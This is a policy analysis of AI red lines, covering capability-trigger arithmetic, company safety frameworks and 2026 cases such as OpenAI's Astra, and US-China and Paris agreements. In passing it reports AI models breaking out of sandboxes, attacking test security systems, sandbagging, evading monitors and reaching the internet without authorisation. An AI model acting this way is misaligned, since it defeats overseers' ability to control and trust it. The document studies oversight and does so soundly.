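| 3 months | 1 month | 1.5 months | 56% |
| 3 months | None (continuous testing) | 1.5 months | 71% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 13% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 59% |
| 1.5 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 13% |

Even with continuous testing, the trigger in this example can't be higher than 71%, because the response still takes six weeks. Preparing safeguards in advance shortens the response, which allows a higher trigger, just as more frequent testing does. If the doubling time halves and nobody changes the schedule, as in the last row, then with a trigger at 35% the model reaches almost three times the dangerous level before the safeguards are ready.

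The most doubtful assumption is that danger rises in proportion to the measure. Suppose an attack has ten steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 11% of its attacks (0.8<sup>10</sup>), while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 90%. The success rate per step rises by less than a quarter, but the share of attacks completed rises more than eightfold. If 99% per step is the dangerous level, models that almost never complete an attack would set off a trigger at 35% of it. Percentages are also awkward because a model that breaks into six out of ten test networks can't double its score. An open-ended measure, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, suits the formula better, but someone would still have to show that it tracks danger.

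Growth may not be smooth either. A trigger at 35% leaves room for one and a half doublings, so a model two doublings ahead of the last one would pass straight through the buffer. Developers can reduce this problem by testing during training as well as afterwards.

The trigger should also be lower to allow for errors in the inputs. If tests may bring out only half of a model's ability, the 35% becomes 18%. If the true dangerous level may be half of what experts think, the trigger falls again, to 9%. A developer can sometimes use a smaller margin if it can stop training within a day of a bad result, because that model's capability then stops growing and *r* is effectively one day. Stopping does not limit the capability of a rival's model, however.

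### Warning lines and stop lines

A trigger at 9% of the dangerous level would catch many harmless models. If each crossing meant a suspension, developers would soon demand a higher threshold, with some justification.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on the cost of an unnecessary suspension compared with that of a missed catastrophe. If a suspension costs $2 billion and would prevent a catastrophe costing $100 billion, suspending a model is worthwhile whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds 2%. For models right at that level, 49 out of 50 suspensions would turn out to be unnecessary. The policy would still be correct, but it would be hard to defend in public. False alarms also make people less likely to respond to the next one. Grace had left an Oxford dormitory for so many alarms that the last one hardly worried her.

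A response that costs less is worth triggering at a lower probability of catastrophe. If a warning costs $20 million in extra tests and preparation, and acting on it would prevent the same catastrophe, the expense is justified once the probability of that catastrophe reaches 0.02%. This is a good reason to have two lines. Larkfield would have to tell the regulator, test more often and get its safeguards ready if it crossed the lower line, and suspend use of the model if it crossed the upper one.

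The warning line also allows a higher stop line. Suppose that after a warning Larkfield tests every month instead of every three months and, with its preparations finished, can carry out a suspension in two weeks. With *d* = 3, *t* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, the stop line can be set at 71% of the dangerous level. The warning must come early enough to leave six weeks for the preparations. In the worst case, a test reveals the crossing three months after it happens, and the preparations finish four and a half months after the crossing. Capability grows by a factor of 2.8 in that time, so the warning line should be set at 25% of the dangerous level (71% divided by 2.8).

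Larkfield gets a warning sooner than it would with a single line at 35%, but can use its model for longer before it has to stop. The arrangement fails if the warning has no real consequences. A developer that files a notice at 25% and keeps testing every three months has lost its margin, because the stop line at 71% assumes monthly tests. The duties that follow a warning therefore need to be as specific as the duty to stop.

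### Who may move the line

Any fixed threshold will eventually be wrong, and one based on compute can end up both missing dangerous models and covering ordinary ones. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* puts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at about 16 months, so a static threshold will miss powerful models trained with less compute. At that rate, a developer in January 2027 would need only about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to match what 10<sup>26</sup> could achieve when California adopted SB 53 in September 2025. After four years, it would need about an eighth of the original amount. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that advances in computing and continued investment could push more models over the threshold, including some from companies the law was never meant to cover.

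The Institute for Law & AI, in its 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, agreed that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete and will need updating. California leaves the updating to its legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and the legislature does not have to adopt them. In the EU, the Commission can amend the compute threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

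An agency can act faster than a legislature, which matters because at Reason's rate, a compute threshold that tracks a fixed level of ability should fall by about 40% in a year, roughly the time that one annual report and one legislative session might take. But an agency that can lower a threshold quickly can usually raise it quickly too, and the pressure to raise it will be greatest when a large company is about to cross it. The company will also know more about the model than anyone else, so its arguments may be hard to answer.

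The rules could keep that speed and avoid the weakness by making a threshold easier to lower than to raise. An agency could lower it on its own authority, but raising it would require public reasons, a waiting period and a vote. A higher threshold would apply only to models whose training had not yet begun, so a developer could not use it to exempt a model that had already crossed the old one. A legislature could also write a schedule into the law, such as halving the compute threshold every 16 months unless it votes otherwise. Each reduction would bring in more small companies, so the law would also need a revenue threshold to exempt them from the heavier duties.

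Somebody should also control changes to the test, because a developer can shift the threshold by changing the test while the agreed number stays the same. Larkfield agreed to suspend its model if the model broke into more than half of a fixed set of ten networks. If Larkfield later replaces four of them with better-defended ones, the threshold is still "more than half", but only a much more capable model would reach it. Networks do need replacing, since defences improve and old tests end up in training data. Larkfield could test the same model on the old and new sets and give the regulator both scores. The regulator could then reset the threshold to mark the same level of ability as before.

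## How company red lines have held up

Most red lines for frontier AI are in safety frameworks that the developers write, apply and revise themselves. METR compared twelve of these frameworks in December 2025 and found that nine had conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Models have now reached several of the red lines, which gives some evidence of how reliable the promises are.

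### A worked example

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) works through one commitment in detail. It concerns an AI's ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

The ideal test would give determined novices basic equipment and the model, and compare them with a control group without the model. Nobody can run this test, because successful participants would have made and released a weapon. A limit eval with a safe laboratory task is more practical. Researchers can also have a human expert play the AI and answer participants' questions in a chat. The transcripts show where novices get stuck, and testers can put the same questions to a real model.

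If the model has the capability, the developer must ensure that even a determined user reliably fails to get such advice from it. The developer must also make it highly unlikely that terrorists could obtain the model's weights, because anyone who has the weights can train away its refusals. A developer that can't do both must not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, Karnofsky expects that the developer would have to pause development when warning signs appeared.

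The halt is what makes the commitment more than a plan. Without it, a developer whose safeguards were late could carry on as before.

### Three frameworks

The table compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that METR examined. Anthropic has since replaced its version.

| Framework | What triggers action | What must follow | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 2.2 (May 2025) | Set levels of ability in weapons of mass destruction and AI research | Stronger security and limits on misuse, with a pause if they are not ready | Chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" |
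| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* 2 (April 2025) | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.0 (September 2025) | "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Safeguards before release, with a hold if they are not ready | Internal governance bodies |

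OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the most detail on who decides. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members for one-year terms, makes the final decision, and may decide without the group. A committee of the board can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but no outside body has to agree to them.

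Red lines also depend on the staff who apply them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Some red lines would take effect late even if everyone applied them honestly. Under the framework, one sign of Critical self-improvement is a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. At that pace, about three new generations would appear in the first three months, before anyone could be sure that the model had met the condition. The framework also accepts an earlier sign, an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist, but this is harder to measure.

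### How the promise to pause changed

OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, allowed further development only of models that scored High or lower once safeguards were in place. The 2025 version calls for a halt until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this wording would let OpenAI end the halt by describing the safeguards, before it had built any of them. Another clause prevents this by requiring sufficient safeguards during development, but OpenAI judges what is sufficient.

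Google DeepMind's commitment was flexible from the beginning. Karnofsky quotes a 2024 version under which the company would pause development or deployment if safeguards were not ready, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise warning tests. The company could therefore continue while monitoring more closely. By version 3.0, the framework covered more dangers, including manipulation and misalignment.

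Anthropic made the biggest change. Its 2023 policy committed the company to pause whenever it could not keep its safety promises. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public risk reports. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

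Kaplan's argument may be correct, but Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it already had competitors. The main change since then was that Anthropic was closer to the lines. A promise is of little use as a red line if the company withdraws it as the triggering condition gets close, though withdrawing it openly is better than keeping it and ignoring it. The risk reports do improve transparency, but they do not oblige Anthropic to stop.

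### A line crossed on suspicion

The best evidence for company red lines is Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections its policy required for models that could substantially help a person with basic technical training make a weapon of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but it could not rule it out, as it had for earlier models. The protections included filters that block dangerous biological and chemical questions, and tighter security around the model's weights.

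This is the right way to treat an uncertain result. Requiring developers to rule out a danger, rather than letting them wait for proof of it, gives them a reason to test well instead of keeping the tests inconclusive. The protections were also a relatively small burden, since Anthropic could still release the model on schedule.

The trigger worked as intended, but Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it activated about a week earlier. The amended standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a highly skilled employee trying to steal the weights. There are good arguments for the change, because stopping such a person is extremely difficult. But the timing suggests that Anthropic adjusted the standard to fit what it could deliver by the release date.

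### GPT-5.3-Codex and an unclear sentence

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards its framework requires at this level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model that acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. If the allegation is right, OpenAI also broke SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

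OpenAI denied the claim. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company said that the framework requires these safeguards only when high hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction. Its tests and Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in the model. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

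The disputed phrase appears in the framework's column describing the risk. The next column, which lists the required safeguards, calls for protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" without mentioning autonomy. The Midas Project's reading is therefore more natural.

An appendix to the document gives OpenAI's position some support by listing a lack of autonomous capability among the claims that can show that the risk from a misaligned model is low enough. But OpenAI would then need evidence that the model lacked this capability, and the company told Fortune that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

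OpenAI published its interpretation together with the release that depended on it, and that timing is more worrying than anything GPT-5.3-Codex is known to have done. A company could avoid this by promising to follow the stricter reading of any unclear clause until it publishes a correction. The California attorney general's office told Fortune it could not confirm or deny any investigation, so nobody with authority has said publicly which reading is right.

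### Astra reaches the Critical line

Six months later, a model came close to OpenAI's highest line, which the company calls Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general instruction. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, met this definition.

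According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model on September 3.

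Under the framework, a Critical rating requires a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the standard. What actually stopped was narrower:

- **Training.** After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. It attributed the slowdown that included this pause to both the break-in and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical.
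- **Work on Astra.** From August 7 OpenAI paused activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security rules. Activities that met them continued.
- **The largest run.** OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra, and restarted it on August 28. Smaller training runs and tests went on in the meantime.

OpenAI restarted the largest run four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical, and released Astra 27 days after first saying that it might be. OpenAI says the necessary safeguards were in place by then. It also made Astra safer partly by training it further. If "development" includes teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, halting all development would have kept Astra in its most dangerous state. A better red line would have specified which kinds of training must stop and which may continue.

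OpenAI also delivered less than it had promised in the framework. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version before releasing Astra. The post on September 1 set out the dangers that the safeguards had to cover, which may count as specifying the safeguards. Outsiders then had two days to examine the standard before the release.

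OpenAI placed substantial safeguards on Astra. It limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On its own, Astra would still have complied with about one request in twelve, so OpenAI relied on other filters to catch those.

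OpenAI also built a test in which agents facing the hardest tasks from ExploitGym could attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, though a model may recognise a test modelled on such a famous incident. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published at the release, OpenAI admitted that Astra could underperform on purpose and escape detection by its monitors, at least when testers pushed it to evade them.

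The episode changed OpenAI's monitoring more than any other practice. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. It estimates that this takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. Because the rule covers every such run, monitoring no longer depends on staff guessing correctly which runs are dangerous.

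On December 1 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The network was well defended and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run was $168. The task was easier because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute still judged that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra.

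The finding does not settle whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough for release. It also came almost three months after the release, which is why the company's own judgement mattered so much in September.

### The missing loss-of-control assessments

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. It describes three tiers of increasing risk for each except manipulation, where its approach is still exploratory.

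In September the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for its major releases since May (a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra). Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group counted at least three violations of SB 53 during the year. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It said it had tested the models under that framework and published the results.

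This answer works fairly well for cyberattacks. The top tier's definition is almost identical to that of Critical, so anyone who knows that Astra is Critical can infer that it belongs in tier 3. The answer does not work for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category, so readers have no published rating from which to infer the tier.

The tier would have been informative. A model is in tier 2 if it matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes evade its monitors during sabotage tasks. A published assessment should explain why this does or does not count as reliable evasion.

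OpenAI has a defence in the document's wording, which promises to use risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. But the document also states that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks and documents the results in the reports California requires. This makes leaving out the whole assessment much harder to defend than leaving out the tier, which might be permissible.

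Astra also appears to have reached the highest of the document's three cyber tiers. The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer's tiers to include at least one that the model has not reached, so OpenAI would need to define a fourth. The Preparedness Framework would also need a new tier, because it has nothing above Critical to indicate when work on a more capable successor should stop.

### Pauses with and without a trigger

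Developers paused work several times in 2026, for different reasons.

| Pause | What prompted it | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might be Critical | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, from August 7 | Possible Critical rating | Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Varied by activity |
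| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, announced November 30 | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

Only the restrictions of August 7 and, in part, the summer's two-week pause followed from a red line that OpenAI had published in advance. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the September halt. That halt had a definite cause, but no published rule is known to have required it. It was still a much better response than in May, when agents also reached the internet and OpenAI kept going. In September, the company acted on a near miss before anyone had reported serious harm.

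OpenAI used the September halt to change the conditions for continuing work. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used for airlines and nuclear plants. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release. An if-then commitment lets work continue until someone finds a danger, whereas a safety case requires someone to justify continuing first. A weak test therefore no longer favours the developer, although OpenAI still judges its own arguments.

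In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic would voluntarily wait until January to begin pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, so that it could improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. It had dropped its promise to pause alone nine months earlier, which suggests that a company can pause without a formal promise. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, and nobody can predict when it will pause again.

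The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is about 5% to 7% of the six-week delay. The estimate comes from a model and depends on assumptions about what share of progress comes from pretraining.

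A simple example shows how such a large reduction is possible. Suppose there is a one in four chance that Anthropic would be the first to build a dangerous model, and that its nearest rival would be ten days behind. If Anthropic is first and waits six weeks, the rival builds one in the meantime, so the pause delays the first dangerous model by only ten days. If another company is ahead anyway, the pause causes no delay. The average delay is 2.5 days. The forecasters used a different calculation, but this one shows why a pause by one company does little to slow the field.

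The estimate measures only how much time the pause gives everyone else, which was not the pause's only purpose. Six weeks of work on security could prevent a theft of the weights even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date as before.

### The pressure on a costly line

A company that has just finished an expensive model has a strong incentive to find a reading of its rules that permits the release. It can do this without being dishonest, because its staff believe in the model, wrote the rules, and can usually remember intending something milder than the text requires. Larkfield, with $50 billion in annual revenue, takes in about $137 million a day. If a new model would add 1% to that, each day of delay costs the company more than California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation.

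Competition is a more respectable reason for exceptions. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, criminals can use that one, and another company's restraint protects hardly anyone. OpenAI's framework therefore allows it to reduce its safeguards in this case. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that reducing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar exception, under which the company would then press the US government to regulate.

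The conditions make the exception hard to abuse in secret, but they let the least careful developer set the standard. If Larkfield's filters stop 99% of attempted misuse and a rival's stop 60%, Larkfield could weaken its filters to 61% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, since a second weakly protected model gives criminals another option. But Larkfield would assess that risk itself, while losing customers to the rival. OpenAI did not rely on the exception when it released Astra, and argued instead that its safeguards were sufficient.

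Rules that bind every developer would remove most of the need for exceptions. According to the news summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has called for common thresholds at which all developers must show that their safeguards are adequate, because a company that holds back alone can lose ground. The proposal does not define the first threshold. Common rules can also protect large companies from new competitors. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said that smaller developers could not easily afford the monitoring OpenAI wants California to require, but that it might be necessary anyway.

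SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework enforceable but lets the company decide what it contains. This is better than a purely voluntary commitment, because the Midas Project can now accuse OpenAI of breaking the law rather than just breaking a promise. But it also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. The attorney general can check whether a company kept a promise to halt development at a stated test score, while almost any decision would satisfy a promise to keep risk "within acceptable levels".

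OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promises to halt development at the Critical level. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI designates as its framework under SB 53, does not include that promise and only prohibits deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The two documents refer to each other, so a court might read them together, but OpenAI could argue that the halt is a voluntary practice that goes beyond the law. OpenAI can also revise the SB 53 framework and publish the change up to 30 days later, which means a company could relax a rule on March 1, release a model on March 2, and disclose the new rule on March 31.

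## Red lines between states

California can fine OpenAI, but no American law binds a developer in Beijing. A company or country that holds back alone may also fall behind. A red line that binds every frontier developer therefore needs an agreement between governments, especially the United States and China. Several texts have appeared since 2024, but none commits a government to stop any activity at a specified point.

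### From Beijing to Paris

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, met in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that no AI system should:

- be capable of copying or improving itself unless people explicitly approve and take part
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
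- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines

The red line on cyberattacks forbids the ability to carry them out, so a model can cross it without attacking anyone. GPT-6 Astra has probably crossed the line as literally worded, since it took over a well-defended test network unaided after testers switched off its safeguards. This had no consequences, because the scientists who drew the line had no power to bind anyone.

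The line on deception protects the other four, which are useless if a system can hide that it has crossed them. It is also the hardest to police, because a regulator has no reason to suspect a system that consistently misleads it. IDAIS would therefore require developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines. It would also give countries access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met a common standard.

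Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, companies began signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and 20 eventually did. They promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, in safety frameworks that it can rewrite. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU also agreed to work on identifying thresholds, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site.

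The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. The text doesn't name any specific red lines, so people who wanted very different rules could all sign. One critic objected that even the examples on the campaign's website have no clear trigger. Models had arguably already crossed the proposed line on weapons of mass destruction, and a ban on AI that threatens many people's jobs would fit the same format.

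An organiser replied that the call was a first step, and that a technical body could work out the details and update them. The organiser argued that nuclear and aviation regulators also use somewhat arbitrary limits, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and that having a limit at all is what matters. That is a good answer to the complaint that any line would be arbitrary. But nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI model, whereas engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps and valves fail. By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement proposed in the call.

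### Limits on use and limits on behaviour

The OECD essay distinguishes limits on how people use AI from limits on what an AI system does. A government ban on using AI for mass surveillance is a limit on use, and it binds the police force or company that would carry out the surveillance. A limit on behaviour would require developers to build systems that refuse to conduct surveillance even when a user orders it.

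Investigators can often enforce a limit on use after someone breaks it, because there is a person to punish. Punishment doesn't help if a system copies itself to machines nobody controls, since no user chose that outcome and punishing someone can't reverse it. Limits on a system's behaviour therefore require evidence before deployment. These limits are also fragile once a developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then retrain it.

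The essay proposes making a limit on behaviour precise by marking where conduct is definitely acceptable and where it definitely isn't, then using specific cases to narrow the grey area between them. Self-replication suits this approach fairly well because it involves identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is harder, since a system that requests more computing power may only be doing its job. The essay concedes that developers of today's language models probably can't prove their systems will stay within such limits, and argues that, if so, they should redesign those systems. Applied strictly, this requirement would prohibit most current frontier models, so the governments that host the developers seem very unlikely to agree to it.

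### The Paris Call

The most recent text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on November 9, 2026. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies had signed by the next day. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026) reported that the list was still open, which probably explains the added governments.

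More importantly, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, so the declaration covers several leading American developers but not the government that could compel them to comply.

Developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories also commit to sharing information and giving early warning, and mention rapid alerts about serious cyber incidents, failures of control and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May 2026 would plausibly count as such a signal, so the declaration covers more than California's reporting duty. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of common incident categories and timely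 sharing, and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline for alerts and no shared limit on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc.

| Text | Who backed it | Limits it names | Response to a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | Scientists | Five | Proposes loss of market access for countries without matching rules |
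| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Each company sets its own | The company withholds or stops the model |
| Global Call, 2025 | More than 200 people and 50 organisations | None | Asks for "robust enforcement" |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | None | None |

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Separately, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents when President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant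 to add guardrails.

In the same November report, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and expected them to exchange methods of testing models before release. Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's account mentions no new agreement on incidents. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the AI dialogue as due that month. Neither government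 is known to have announced a result.

Chinese commentators have identified the same gaps. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 listed what the November China-US talks on AI should settle: which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control, which incidents to report and how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a government that doesn't comply. The social media account is close to China's state broadcaster, so the list may reflect official thinking, though it isn't an official position.

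The channel will also depend on what each government knows. The US government can alert China to an incident at an American company only if the company has reported it, and no federal law clearly requires the company to do so. A working channel may therefore go unused even when an incident has occurred.

### What makes a line credible

A red line between states deters a rival only if a crossing would be visible, the threatened response is feasible, and the state that drew the line would rather act than back down. Suppose a government would gain $30 billion by secretly crossing a line, and the agreed response would cost it $100 billion. If each condition independently holds nine times in ten, the response follows a crossing 73% of the time (0.9<sup>3</sup>), and the expected cost of $73 billion far exceeds the gain. If the other two conditions are unchanged but the state that drew the line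 would act only three times in ten, the expected cost falls to $24 billion, which is less than the gain.

Whether a state would respond to a crossed red line depends on what each choice would cost it. If cutting off trade would cost $40 billion and ignoring the crossing would cost $25 billion, the state will probably ignore it, and its rival can work this out in advance. A harsher threat may not help, because carrying it out would usually cost the state more. A smaller response that the state would actually carry out can deter better.

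President Barack Obama's warning to Syria shows how a red line can go wrong. In August 2012 he called the use of chemical weapons a red line. A year later a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by the American government's count. The attack was visible and the United States could have struck back, but Obama asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give. He then accepted a Russian-backed deal for Syria to give up its chemical arsenal. The deal led to the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, so the threat had some value even though Obama never carried it out.

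The first difficulty in setting red lines between the United States and China is that each country needs to see what the other is doing. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each is confident enough that the other is restrained too. Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the international body against money laundering, proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs rather than a general speed for AI. These signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI itself, attempts by models to manipulate their tests, or unusual growth in computing power. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards, the countries would slow or stop specified kinds of development. Perfect verification is impossible, so the aim would be to make cheating risky and expensive enough that complying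 is the better choice.

### Gaps and small steps

A rival that wants to avoid a confrontation can look for a way around the line. The political scientist Dan Altman studies the fait accompli, in which a state takes something and leaves its opponent to choose between accepting the loss and escalating. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), he counted 112 seizures of territory between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a public threat made a state hand over territory.

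In *Advancing without Attacking* (2018), Altman argues that states in a crisis look for ways to gain ground without crossing the line that would start a war. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin, which the Western powers could have reopened only by force. They flew supplies in instead, and the Soviets could have stopped the planes only by shooting them down. Each side had found a gap in the other's red lines. A red line has such gaps when it is imprecise, covers only part of what it should protect, or depends on facts that nobody can verify.

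The Syrian deal also left a gap. Syria didn't have to give up its chlorine, which has ordinary industrial uses, and UN-backed investigators later blamed government forces for chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015. These killed far fewer people than the sarin attack, and the United States did not respond to them with force.

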